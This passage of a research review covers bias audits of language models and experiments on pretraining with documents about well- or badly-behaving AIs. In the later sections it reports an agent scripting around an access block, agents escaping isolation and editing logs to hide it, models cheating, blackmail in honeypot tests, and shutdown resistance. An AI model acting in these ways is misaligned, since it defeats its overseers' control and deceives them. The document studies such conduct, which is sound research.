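| Phi | 41.8 → 2.9 | 7.5 → 7.3 | 34.2 → 33.1 | 13.8 → 7.0 |

The correction removed between 85% and 93% of the internal gap. After fine-tuning, the behavioural gap was smaller in eight of nine cases. This is statistically significant, but the test counts only how often the gap shrank, and on income it shrank by no more than 3%. The changes on credit were larger but went in both directions, and results on this small dataset varied a lot. The summary of the study's first version reports improvements of up to 82% in the behavioural gap, far more than the early correction achieves by itself in the table.

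Combining the early correction with swapping sometimes helped much more than either alone. When the researchers froze the language models and trained a simple classifier on their representations, Llama's employment gap was 8.4 points. The early correction lowered it to 7.1, swapping the gender in the classifier's training records to 8.0, and both together to 1.4. The same happened with Gemma and Phi. But the combination barely helped on income, and it did little for employment when the researchers fine-tuned the language models themselves.

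### Why prompting and fine-tuning give different results

Bias from pretraining carries over much more reliably to a prompted model than to a fine-tuned one, probably mainly because fine-tuning adds training data with its own biases. That data can bring back a removed bias or create one in a model that never had it, as happened in the RoBERTa model without pretraining. A prompt can change how strongly a bias shows, but it doesn't change the associations in the weights.

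Part of the difference comes from the measures. Sivakumar and colleagues used one measure throughout, whereas most of the earlier studies compared different measures, such as the probability of a pronoun and errors in classifying biographies. Such measures can disagree even if the underlying bias hasn't changed. But this can't explain the whole difference, because Kaneko and colleagues also used the same behavioural measures throughout fine-tuning and saw the bias increase.

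The amount and subject of the later data also seem to matter. Debiasing held up best on the task with only 5,700 examples, and RoBERTa kept its bias against "gay" when no comment in the fine-tuning data mentioned the word. Instruction tuning may leave occupational stereotypes in place for a similar reason, since most requests to an assistant have little to do with whether a nurse is a man or a woman. If so, an early correction of those stereotypes should survive instruction tuning fairly well, but would be at risk if someone fine-tuned the model on biased hiring records.

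## Audits of chat models for hidden racial and gender bias

Developers of chat models have dealt with bias mainly through post-training rather than by swapping or resampling data. Post-training rewards even-handed answers and teaches a model to refuse requests for stereotypes. Audits can therefore show whether a model that gives good answers is still biased, but they provide only indirect evidence about data rebalancing.

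### Judging people by their dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a technique from linguistics, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up" became "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each text into a prompt like "a person who says this tends to be" and compared the probabilities that language models gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". The prompts never mentioned race. Using unrelated tweets in the two dialects instead of translated pairs gave similar results overall.

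The researchers tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and compared the models' adjectives with those that Americans had chosen to describe African Americans in surveys since 1933. Three of the five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly to the dialect ("ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid") were also among the top five in the surveys of 1933 and 1951. On average, the models' adjectives were less favourable than those in any of the surveys. But when asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant".

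The dialect also affected decisions. The models tended to match its speakers with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and speakers of standard English with jobs like professor or economist. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they chose conviction for 68.7% of the tweets in African American English and 62.1% of those in standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. No court would decide a case this way, so these numbers show the direction of the effect but little about its size in practice. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard English couldn't explain the effect.

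To see what post-training changes, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when the question named the group. For speakers of the dialect, it did not change significantly, going from −1.15 to −1.03. So the gap grew because the direct answers improved, and there is no good evidence that prejudice against the dialect got worse. GPT-3.5 is also a later model, so human feedback may not be the only difference that matters.

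Their explanation is that developers correct the racism they know about. Filters remove openly racist text and human feedback discourages openly racist answers, but the common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. The word lists for gender swapping had a similar gap, since they left out first names. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the data and retraining a model.

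### Word associations in models that pass direct tests

Psychologists have a similar problem with people who sincerely reject prejudice but still associate some groups with bad things. They often use association tests, which measure how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted this idea to eight chat models from 2023 and 2024. One of them, GPT-4, did very well on direct tests. For example, when a question didn't contain enough information to pick a person, it said so 98% of the time.

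The association test gives a model two words for groups, such as "girl" and "boy", and asks it to write one of them after each word on a list. Let $a$ and $b$ be the group words, and $X_a$ and $X_b$ the words that a stereotype links to each. If $N$ counts the pairings, the preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), defines the score as

$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(a,X_a)}{N(a,X_a)+N(a,X_b)} + \frac{N(b,X_b)}{N(b,X_a)+N(b,X_b)} - 1.$$

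A score of 1 means every pairing fits the stereotype, and 0 means no bias. In one answer, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" after five of seven sciences, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

In a second test, the models make decisions. For example, a model writes profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then suggests which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. Most of the models tended to give Ben the management workshop. Across the eight models, each test found significant bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, although on sexual orientation the bias favoured gay people. The models refused about 20% of the decisions but none of the word pairings, so their safety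 training apparently hadn't taught them to treat the pairings as sensitive.

In the surname experiment, which found no reliable link between associations and decisions, the models scored each applicant separately. Bai and colleagues instead had models choose between two people, because psychologists have found that comparisons reveal this kind of bias better. They also wrote the decisions to match the associations and to seem harmless. Their test is therefore good at finding bias, but it probably overstates how often ordinary requests would produce biased answers.

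Another problem with GPT-4's perfect score is that "black" and "white" are also colours. The models showed less bias when the test used African names instead.

### When "black" could mean a colour

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) used this ambiguity in *Aligned but Blind*. They compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training, so both versions had learned from the same pretraining text. They used 9,232 prompts, some direct and some indirect. In the direct prompts, the model had to rate how far it agreed that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In the indirect prompts, it had to pair the words itself. An unbiased model would agree with none of the direct statements and, in the indirect task, pair "black" with the negative word about half the time.

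| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the stereotype (direct) | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Pairs "black" with the negative word (indirect) | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Post-training greatly reduced the bias on direct prompts but increased it on indirect ones. The indirect bias seemed to depend on what the words meant. The post-trained model gave the biased answer 38.5% of the time when the indirect prompts used names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake", and 93.6% of the time when they made clear that the words were colours, which was about the same as for the ambiguous words.

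To find out how a model reads the ambiguous words, the researchers looked inside the smaller Llama 3 8B:

1. They asked the model whether a placeholder word refers to race or colour, and recorded the probability of each answer.
2. They ran an indirect prompt and saved the model's representation of "black" or "white".
3. They asked the first question again, with the saved representation in place of the placeholder's, and recorded how the probabilities changed.

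They repeated this for every layer and averaged the changes into a score,

$$r = \Delta P(\text{colour}) - \Delta P(\text{race}).$$

A positive score means the model represents the word more as a colour than as a race. The post-trained model scored 0.188 for the ambiguous words, almost the same as the 0.189 for words clearly marked as colours. It scored −0.345 for names, so it could represent race when the prompt made race obvious. Before post-training, all the scores were close to zero.

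Sun and colleagues propose that post-training reduces a model's racial bias only when the model represents a word as being about race. If it represents "black" as a colour, it can still pair the word with "guilty". They tested this by making the 8B model more likely to represent the words as racial. First, they replaced its representations of "black" and "white" with ones taken from the phrase "Race: black and white". This lowered the share of biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%, and replacing them in the early layers worked best. Then they fine-tuned the model on 431 examples in which an ambiguous question gets an answer about race, which lowered the share to 42.4%.

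The fine-tuning also lowered agreement with the direct stereotypes, from 61.1% to between 0.5% and 15.1%, depending on which layers were trained. However, training all the layers or only the late ones left the model without a clear answer on about 17% of questions from another bias test, up from 0.7%. Training only the early layers raised that share to just 3.7%.

The second experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Many of the 431 answers may teach a model more than the meaning of a word. One is about how Black and white employees often experience workplace policies differently because of corporate bias, and a model could learn from it to be wary of discrimination in general. Replacing the representations avoids this problem, but it had a smaller effect. The 8B model is also an imperfect substitute for the 70B one. It agreed with 61.1% of the direct stereotypes even after post-training,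 so it had much less of the carefulness that the explanation relies on.

It is also debatable whether pairing the colour black with unpleasant words is racial bias. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial. That standard is reasonable for a product that millions of people use, but broad for deciding what a model has learned about Black people.

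Adding text about race reduced the bias, which is relevant to data rebalancing because scrubbing removes such text. If a model has to notice race to discount it, scrubbing could make some biases worse.

### Hiring prompts with realistic detail

Companies that use a chat model to screen applicants can tell it not to discriminate, and earlier studies had found that this works. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether it still works when the prompt looks more like a real hiring process. They gave models the same CV with different names and pronouns and compared how often each version got an interview. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, from a short reminder of the law to a long statement about equal opportunity.

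With simple prompts, the difference was close to zero. It grew to as much as 12 percentage points when the researchers added a company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, and in some tests an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For Mistral Small 24B, it rose from 2 points to 11. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned first, but returned when the prompt also asked them to be highly selective.

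In every case where a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The researchers suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description caused this, but deleting it made little difference. Another guess is that post-training overcorrected, as debiasing methods sometimes do. The experiments can't settle whether it did, because they included no models without post-training.

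The bias runs in the opposite direction from what Hofmann and Bai found. These studies differ in their models, in whether they signal race by a dialect or a name, and in whether the model judges one person or compares two. A single model could plausibly favour a Black applicant's CV and still rate a tweet in African American English unfavourably. Summing up a model's racial bias in one number is therefore risky.

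The models also responded to indirect signals of race. When Karvonen and Marks replaced the names on CVs with membership in a college's alumni network, the open models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The models' written reasoning did not reveal these biases. For 63 CVs on which changing the candidate's race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, its reasoning never mentioned either.

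Changing the models' representations worked better than warning them. The researchers took the average representation of prompts about Black people and about white people, and found the direction $u$ that separates them. They did the same for gender. They then moved every representation $v$ to the midpoint $b$ along that direction:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u.$$

This brought the gaps below 2.5 points in all the open models they tried, and usually below 1. It reduced the gap between colleges too, although they had found the direction using names and explicit mentions of race. A college also indicates prestige, so this result is the best evidence that the models were treating the colleges as a sign of race. The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

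Here, hiding race from the model reduced bias, whereas in the study by Sun and colleagues, making race more visible reduced it. The two results are compatible if the bias arises differently in each case. A hiring model seems to infer race from a name and use it in the decision, so removing race helps. The Llama model seems to pair words by their colour associations without treating them as racial, so removing race would not remove those associations.

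### Gender that a model encodes but doesn't express

Two studies from 2026 compare the gender associations inside a model with what it writes. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, had three small chat models continue sentences such as "My friend is a nurse". For each occupation, they counted how many continuations made the person female ($n_F$), male ($n_M$) or neither ($n_N$), and computed

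$$\text{bias} = \frac{n_F - n_M}{n_F + n_M + n_N}.$$

For the same sentences, the researchers also measured how far the model's representation leaned towards the female or male end of a gender direction. They then fine-tuned each model on more than 12,000 examples from datasets about bias. The word "alignment" in the title refers to this fine-tuning, although the models had already been through ordinary post-training.

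In Llama 3.1 8B, the fine-tuning moved the score for "electrician" from −0.90 to −0.17. The differences between occupations inside the model also shrank, but stayed larger than chance would explain. The title slightly overstates the result, since the encoded bias did fall. When the researchers asked the model to describe each person as people would have in the 1950s, the stereotypes returned almost in full. Taken alone, this isn't very worrying, because the researchers more or less asked for stereotypes, and an unbiased model should still be able to describe what people thought then.

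More troublingly, fine-tuning didn't reduce the bias in bedtime stories, where nobody had asked for stereotypes, even though it cut the bias in short reading exercises for English learners from 0.28 to 0.08. Removing the gender direction from the model's representations did reduce the bias in bedtime stories, so the associations that remained inside the model after fine-tuning were still affecting what it wrote.

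Bouchouchi and colleagues found a strong correlation between encoded and expressed bias, unlike Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues. They attribute this to using the same sentences for both measurements. But they also asked an easier question. They tested whether the occupations a model associates with women internally are also the ones it associates with women in its text, while Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether models with more internal bias behave worse than other models. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) compared BERT with two versions of Llama 2 and found the closest match between internal and expressed stereotypes in the version tuned for chat, so post-training doesn't always make them diverge.

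Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, studied four models that answer questions about images. The researchers generated pictures of people at work, with faces and other signs of gender hidden. When they asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost always avoided mentioning gender. When they asked the models to guess the person's gender, most answers were "male", even for many jobs held mostly by women.

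| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Pictures called male, lowest to highest of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% |
| Florist | 66% | 82–88% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72–97% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12–40% |

The researchers then measured what the models encoded. These models split an image into patches and form a representation of each. The researchers took the 20 words closest to each patch's representation from a collection of male words ("father", "boy") and female words ("mother", "girl"), and scored the patch by how many were female. For pictures of florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the score leaned female in the middle layers and dropped sharply before the last layer. Male associations didn't fade like this. So for some pictures, a model encoded a female association but still answered "male".

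A version of one of the models without instruction tuning showed a milder form of the same drop, which suggests that pretraining created the pattern and post-training strengthened it. This is some reason to examine the pretraining data. Marin-Llobet and colleagues compare their result to Gonen and Goldberg's finding that gender associations in word embeddings also survived debiasing.

The score depends on translating image patches into words, which is least reliable in a model's early layers. It correlated only moderately (0.52) with a probe trained on pictures of people whose gender was visible. Adding a female direction to a model's middle layers changed a "male" answer to "female", while a random change of the same size didn't. So the associations the score measures can affect answers, although it is still unclear what suppresses them in the later layers.

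### Newer models and unseen training data

The models in most of these audits are old by the standards of late 2026. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, tested newer ones in January 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They told each model that it had decided to hire a candidate, gave only the candidate's sex, and had it fill in a personality questionnaire about the person. They measured stereotyping by the difference between the average answers for women and men, divided by how much the answers vary:

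$$d = \frac{M_{\text{female}} - M_{\text{male}}}{(SD_{\text{female}} + SD_{\text{male}})/2}.$$

Claude scored 1.49 on emotionality in English and 2.04 in Korean. When people describe themselves, women and men differ by 0.98 in the United States and 0.41 in South Korea. In English, GPT-5.2 scored 1.76 and Gemini scored 0.81. Three models built mainly for East Asian languages scored between 0.06 and 0.54 across four languages.

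The comparison with people probably makes the models look worse than they are. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time, the denominator of $d$ is small, so $d$ is large even when the averages are close. The questionnaire also had no neutral option, so a model couldn't answer that sex was uninformative. The differences between languages are harder to dismiss. The questions on which a model distinguished most between women and men varied a lot by language, so a correction that works in English may not work in Korean.

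Choi and colleagues can't say why Claude stereotypes more in Korean. The Korean pretraining text may contain stronger stereotypes, or post-training may have used too few Korean examples. Sun and colleagues compared a model before and after post-training, which narrows down when a bias appeared but doesn't identify the documents that caused it. Outsiders can't make this comparison for a closed model.

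Without the training data, auditors also can't tell whether rebalancing failed or was never tried. If a model is biased against speakers of African American English, its developers may have balanced the dialects in the pretraining text and seen the bias return, or they may never have considered dialect, and the model would give the same answers in either case. Finding out which changes to the text would have helped requires making them and training the model again, as Nadkarni and colleagues did with OLMo 2.

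## What the debiasing record predicts for stories about AI

None of the debiasing studies trained a model on text about AIs, so they can suggest the effects of such text only by analogy. The analogy is useful only if it yields predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. Each of the five predictions below comes from a particular finding and compares a model trained on stories or documents about well-behaved AIs with a model that had the same training without them.

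### Five predictions

The model's conduct should improve most on tests that resemble the stories. Chen and colleagues found that swapping removed about nine tenths of the gender gap on a test built from swapped pairs, but hardly any of the gap between real women and men. If the stories show AIs calmly accepting a shutdown, the model should do much better on a test that threatens it with shutdown, but only a little better on one where it has to admit a mistake in a company's accounts. If misconduct fell by the same proportion on both tests, the prediction would be wrong. Comparing percentage points would be misleading because the tests may start from different levels. Falls from 60% to 20% and from 6% to 2% are both falls of two thirds, although the first is ten times as large in points.

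Later training on other data should outweigh the stories, just as fine-tuning data outweighed pretraining when Steed and colleagues had RoBERTa classify biographies. To check, researchers would put both models through the same later training. Let $m$ be the rate of misconduct without the stories and $m_s$ the rate with them, and let $m'$ and $m'_s$ be the same rates after the later training. The share of the stories' effect that survives is

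$$k = \frac{m' - m'_s}{m - m_s}.$$

The prediction fails if $k$ stays close to 1. The test needs dilemmas hard enough that some misconduct remains. Otherwise, both later rates will be near zero, and $k$ will be small regardless of whether the stories' influence changed.

This is the least certain of the five predictions. RoBERTa kept its bias against "gay" when the later data never mentioned the word, and instruction tuning hardly changed which occupations Mistral and Falcon were most biased about. What a model learns from stories about AI could well survive post-training that never deals with AI.

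Training on the stories should change what a model says about itself more than what it does. In the Llama model that Sun and colleagues studied, post-training nearly eliminated agreement with racist statements while making biased word pairings more common. A model trained on the stories might likewise say it would never blackmail anyone, then blackmail someone in a honeypot test, a staged scenario that tempts it to misbehave. The prediction is wrong if misconduct in such tests falls as much as the model's self-descriptions improve. The gap may be smaller than the one Sun and colleagues found, because post-training had probably rewarded good answers to direct questions, whereas a story mostly shows what an AI does. This reasoning applies less to documents that simply assert that the assistant is honest, which are closer to training on direct questions.

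If the stories don't change the model's representations, ordinary retraining should bring the old conduct back. This prediction is based on Orgad and colleagues' work with RoBERTa. After they trained it on balanced biographies, gender was still easy to read from its representations, and most of the bias returned when they retrained the last layer. To test the prediction for stories about AI, researchers would need to measure both the model's representations and its conduct after retraining. The prediction would be wrong if the representations had barely changed but the good conduct lasted. Measuring the representations is harder than it was for gender, because researchers would have to decide what a probe should look for. They could test whether the model represents "an AI assistant" more like a trustworthy character or a treacherous one.

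The choice of retraining data matters too. Orgad and colleagues retrained on the original, biased biographies. The equivalent for an AI's conduct would be ordinary web text, which includes fiction about murderous computers. Retraining on maths problems is much less likely to change how a model portrays AIs, so if the old conduct came back after that, it would be stronger evidence that the stories had only a superficial effect.

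Finally, cues that the stories don't cover should still trigger the old pattern. When Chen and colleagues made a simple program ignore every gender word on their list, it still recognised women and men at different rates, because other words also indicated gender. Suppose all the stories are in English and feature a polite assistant with a friendly name. The model might still misbehave when its instructions call it HAL 9000, put it in charge of a missile system, or are written in Korean. Researchers could test this by changing only the cue in the same dilemma. If the stories reduced misconduct by the same proportion with every cue, the prediction would be wrong.

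### Where the two problems differ

A swapped copy differs from its original only in the gendered words, so a model can't use anything else to tell them apart. Stories about good AIs aren't matched to older fiction about AI in this way. They may share a style, a period or a set of names that the older fiction lacks. A model can then predict both kinds of text well by associating good AIs with the new kind and bad AIs with the old. A prompt that resembles the old fiction would still bring out a bad AI. This puts stories at a disadvantage compared with swapping and makes the prediction about uncovered cues more likely to hold.

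Swapping also has a natural stopping point, because the goal is to treat two groups alike and the bias score changes sign if swapping goes too far. Stories give a one-sided picture of one character, and there is no obvious score at which a developer should stop adding them. A model trained on too many stories might, for example, be too trusting when checking another AI's work.

But a one-sided picture also has an advantage. Swapping is meant to make a model ignore a feature, one word list at a time, while stories are meant to make a certain kind of character more likely, and traits tend to go together in characters. On the persona account of Marks and colleagues, a model that learns that the assistant admits mistakes should also predict that it will be honest about other things. If that is right, improvements should spread well beyond the situations in the stories, contrary to the first prediction.

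Another difference is how much the rest of the text supports the old pattern. Most nurses are women, and this shows up in news reports, biographies, novels and hospital websites. A model that drops the association gets worse at predicting all of them, so further training on ordinary text pushes the model back towards it. Training a language model doesn't change who becomes a nurse, but it partly determines how the model itself behaves. A document describing a new model as honest may be false when a developer writes it but match the model's behaviour once post-training ends. Both predictions about later training could fail for this reason.

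The advantage is shrinking, because there are now true reports of AIs behaving badly. Mustafa Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, describes about 1,200 AI agents that were told to maximise their score on a benchmark and were supposedly sealed off from each other. They built a message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, broke out onto the internet and edited their logs to hide what they had done. Future models will probably train on accounts of this. A developer can honestly contradict a science fiction plot but not a true report, though stories can still show an AI that acts differently.

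Stories can also give reasons, which a swapped pronoun can't. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the character and values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and it relies heavily on giving reasons. Askell and colleagues believe that training on even a narrow behaviour can change a model's broader picture of itself. For example, if Claude always had to recommend professional help when people discuss their feelings, even when this didn't help them, it might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the people it talks to. Askell and colleagues therefore explain most of their rules, hoping that Claude will apply the reasons to situations that no rule anticipates.

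They present this as their current understanding, and a plausible explanation isn't evidence that explained rules work better. The closest thing in the debiasing record is the set of examples that Sun and colleagues used to make Llama more aware of race, some of which explained how discrimination works. But nobody compared that set with a version that left out the explanations. That comparison would be easy to make with stories. One set would show an AI accepting a shutdown, and the other would also show why it accepted.

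### A drop in the ocean

Some people think text about AIs has too little influence to matter either way. The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies to readers who feared that the group's scenario, in which a future AI develops dangerous goals, would help create such an AI. The group answers that any one story is "a drop in the ocean", because models already train on thousands of stories about good AIs, thousands about bad ones and millions about people.

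It also argues that post-training matters more than pretraining, pointing out that Claude 4 mostly acts like the helpful assistant it learned to be in post-training, not like the Terminator. Claude 4 also seems to share Anthropic's interest in altruism and animal rights, which most writers on the internet care less about. When Claude does misbehave, for instance by flattering users, the group usually attributes this to what post-training rewarded.

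The group's other example is a coding agent at the company Replit that edited a file its users had told it not to edit. After Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a script to get around the block and then tried to talk people into making the edit. The group thinks that training on hard tasks makes models prioritize success above all, and that this training will influence models' values more as it takes up a larger share of computing power. It admits it has no formal argument for the second claim.

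The best evidence here comes from an experiment at Anthropic, where Hu and colleagues trained Claude on invented documents describing how often Claude cheats on tasks. Claude then cheated more, but every kind of post-training that addressed its behaviour sharply reduced the increase, though a slight one remained in one case. This is what we would expect from Steed and colleagues' results. But the experiment doesn't show what happens in situations that post-training never addressed. A reader of Hu and colleagues' post raised this objection and suggested that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on characters it learned in pretraining. RoBERTa's lasting bias against "gay" fits that suggestion.

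The argument about a single story is a good reply to worried readers, but it doesn't apply to a developer, who controls how many such stories go into the training data. The AI Futures Project itself says that if bad stories turned out to matter, companies could leave them out or add a million stories about AIs that cooperate with people.

Under Silverbook's guesses about the fiction in a training set, adding one good novel of 100,000 words would raise the share in which the AI behaves well from 30% to 30.007%. Adding six billion words of such stories would raise it to 90%. At his prices this would cost about $140,000, and the new stories would make up only 0.6% of the training text. The share of stories is a crude measure of influence, though, since the Hyperstition project's stories seemed to work less well than dense statements. An expert who spoke to the AI Futures Project was more worried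 about text that names a specific model than about text on AIs in general.

Adding more data doesn't solve every problem. Researchers who swapped pronouns could add a swapped copy of every sentence, the most the method allows, and their models still learned bias from proxies. More stories of the same kind might strengthen the effect where it already exists and do nothing for situations the stories leave out.

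### What the text should say about the model

Anyone who changes training text also has to decide what the model should learn instead. In debiasing, people disagree about whether a model should treat groups alike or reflect real differences between them. Demographic parity requires a model to give positive answers equally often for every group. Equalised odds requires it to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate for every group.

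These standards conflict in the toxicity data that Chen and colleagues used, because comments about men were toxic slightly more often than comments about women. A perfect classifier would satisfy equalised odds but fail demographic parity, since it would flag comments about men more often. Resampling brought the model closer to parity than a perfect classifier would be. Chen and colleagues cite proofs that a yes-or-no classifier can't satisfy several common standards at once unless the outcome is equally frequent in both groups.

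The right target depends on what the program is for. An estimate of how many nurses are women should match the real figure, but gender should make no difference in screening applicants for a nursing job.

The corresponding choice for an AI is whether to train it on an accurate description of itself or an ideal one. An accurate description would mention that models like it have cheated and lied in tests, which could make the model more likely to do the same. If the description is instead of an AI that never does such things, the model might claim to be honest while behaving no better than before.

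Askell and colleagues try to combine the two. They give plain facts, such as that Claude can lack lasting memory and that many copies of it can run at once. They also admit that Claude's behaviour may not match their description, and promise to report where it doesn't. But they ask Claude to treat safety and ethics as "ideals to strive for", even if it falls short of them. They tell Claude it is a new kind of entity, which needn't resemble the robots of science fiction or share the character of other AI systems. This avoids a false claim about Claude's past behaviour while giving it a better model to follow than existing fiction.

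The most disputed part of the document is about whether Claude's welfare matters. Askell and colleagues write that Claude's moral status is "deeply uncertain" and that this is reason enough for caution. Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, objects to telling a model this in training. He argues that AIs aren't conscious, and that a system that believes it may have rights could be impossible to control. In an interview reported in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), he called protecting the welfare of models "very dangerous". He also called a passage telling Claude it may act as a conscientious objector a self-fulfilling prophecy.

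Part of his objection is that if Anthropic trains Claude on text saying that it might be conscious, Claude's later remarks to that effect show only that the training worked. This is right, and it fits the Pangolin experiment, in which a model acted out a description it had learned. But the same point applies equally to a model that learned to deny being conscious. Askell and colleagues tell Claude that its reports about its inner workings may be inaccurate. Robert Long, a philosopher who directs the AI welfare organisation Eleos, also distrusts such reports, according to *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle*. He still thinks it is worth asking models about themselves, partly because their answers could become more meaningful as they improve.

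Suleyman's case is weaker on accuracy. He states flatly that AIs are not conscious, but he argues that consciousness is "very likely" biological and grants that the science isn't settled. A strictly accurate self-description would have to include that doubt, even if it put the chance of consciousness far lower than Anthropic's wording might suggest.

Suleyman's argument about control doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious. Like the stories about good AIs, it rests on the idea that what a model learns about itself changes how it acts. The escaped agents don't support this idea much, because Suleyman presents them as systems that acted as they did without believing they had rights. He asks readers to imagine how much worse it would have been if they had believed it. Askell and colleagues expect nearly the opposite. They think a secure sense of identity will make Claude steadier, and something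 like existential dread could lead it to make bad choices.

In an earlier essay, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, Suleyman proposed that an AI should present itself only as an AI and never claim to have feelings. If the debiasing record is a guide, training a model to deny having feelings could change what it says about them without changing how it reacts to a shutdown. Microsoft's draft code of conduct addresses behaviour directly by barring the company's models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. Anthropic also wants Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, so the two companies want much the same behaviour but disagree about which self-description will produce it.

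Researchers could help settle this by training two copies of a model on sets of documents that differ only in their claims about the model's moral status, much as gender-swapped texts differ only in gender. They would then compare how often each copy resists shutdown when it can.

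## Pretraining experiments with documents about good and bad AIs

Documents about well-behaved AIs can strongly change which action a model chooses in a written dilemma. In the main pretraining experiment, they reduced the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%, and most of the difference remained after post-training. Results from other experiments conflict on how long such effects last. In one from late 2026, a model came to endorse the content of its documents but still turned out worse after further training.

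### Four models and 15 million documents

For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, and midtraining another 50 billion. Only the text about AI differed:

- The baseline model trained on ordinary text.
- The filtered model trained on text without most documents about AI. A word list excluded any document with a name like "HAL 9000" or "OpenAI", or with a word like "robot" alongside one like "kills". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining text.
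- The bad-AI model trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AIs that behave badly, which made up about 1% of the total.
- The good-AI model trained on ordinary text plus the same share of documents about AIs that behave well.

The test has 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad action. In one, the model must design its own successor, and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook. The right answers are clear, at least to a capable model. GPT-5.2 chose the bad action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

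Several language models then used the article questions to write almost 15 million documents, including research papers, news reports and film plots. For each question, they wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation acts well and about as many in which it acts badly. The good AIs often consider the bad action before rejecting it. The models wrote no documents for the textbook questions, so results on those questions show whether the effect carries over to other dilemmas.

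The table gives the share of bad choices. It includes extra models trained on the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in a final stretch of one billion tokens after it. After post-training, each model's prompt described it as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Text about AI | Matched questions, before post-training | Held-out questions, before | Matched questions, after | Held-out questions, after |
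|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (baseline) | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad AIs, throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Bad AIs, midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% | 38% |
| Bad AIs, final stretch only | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |
| Good AIs, throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Good AIs, midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 14% | 13% |
| Good AIs, final stretch only | 1% | 1% | 9% | 9% |
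| Filtered, plus good AIs throughout | 4% | 4% | 7% | 6% |

### Before post-training

The good-AI documents reduced bad choices by about four fifths on the matched questions and by slightly more on the held-out ones. This counts against the prediction that improvements would be largest on the situations in the documents. But the held-out questions have the same format, author and subject as the matched ones, so the result shows only that the effect extends to new dilemmas of a similar kind.

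A personality questionnaire tested the models on subjects less closely related to the documents. The good-AI model scored lower than the baseline on Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but scores on the five standard traits, such as openness and agreeableness, differed little. Tice and colleagues conclude that the documents may have had a fairly narrow effect on personality. Post-training then removed most of the differences.

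The main comparison is weaker evidence that bad-AI documents do harm than it first appears. A model that guessed would choose the bad action 50% of the time, as would one that always picked the first option, because every question appeared in both orders. The bad-AI model chose it 51% of the time, about what guessing would produce, and did no worse than the baseline on the held-out questions. The baseline also favoured one position more than the other models did, so part of its 45% may come from that bias. The models that got the bad-AI documents late provide stronger evidence, because they chose the bad action in 60% to 74% of cases, well above chance, on both sets of questions.

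### After post-training

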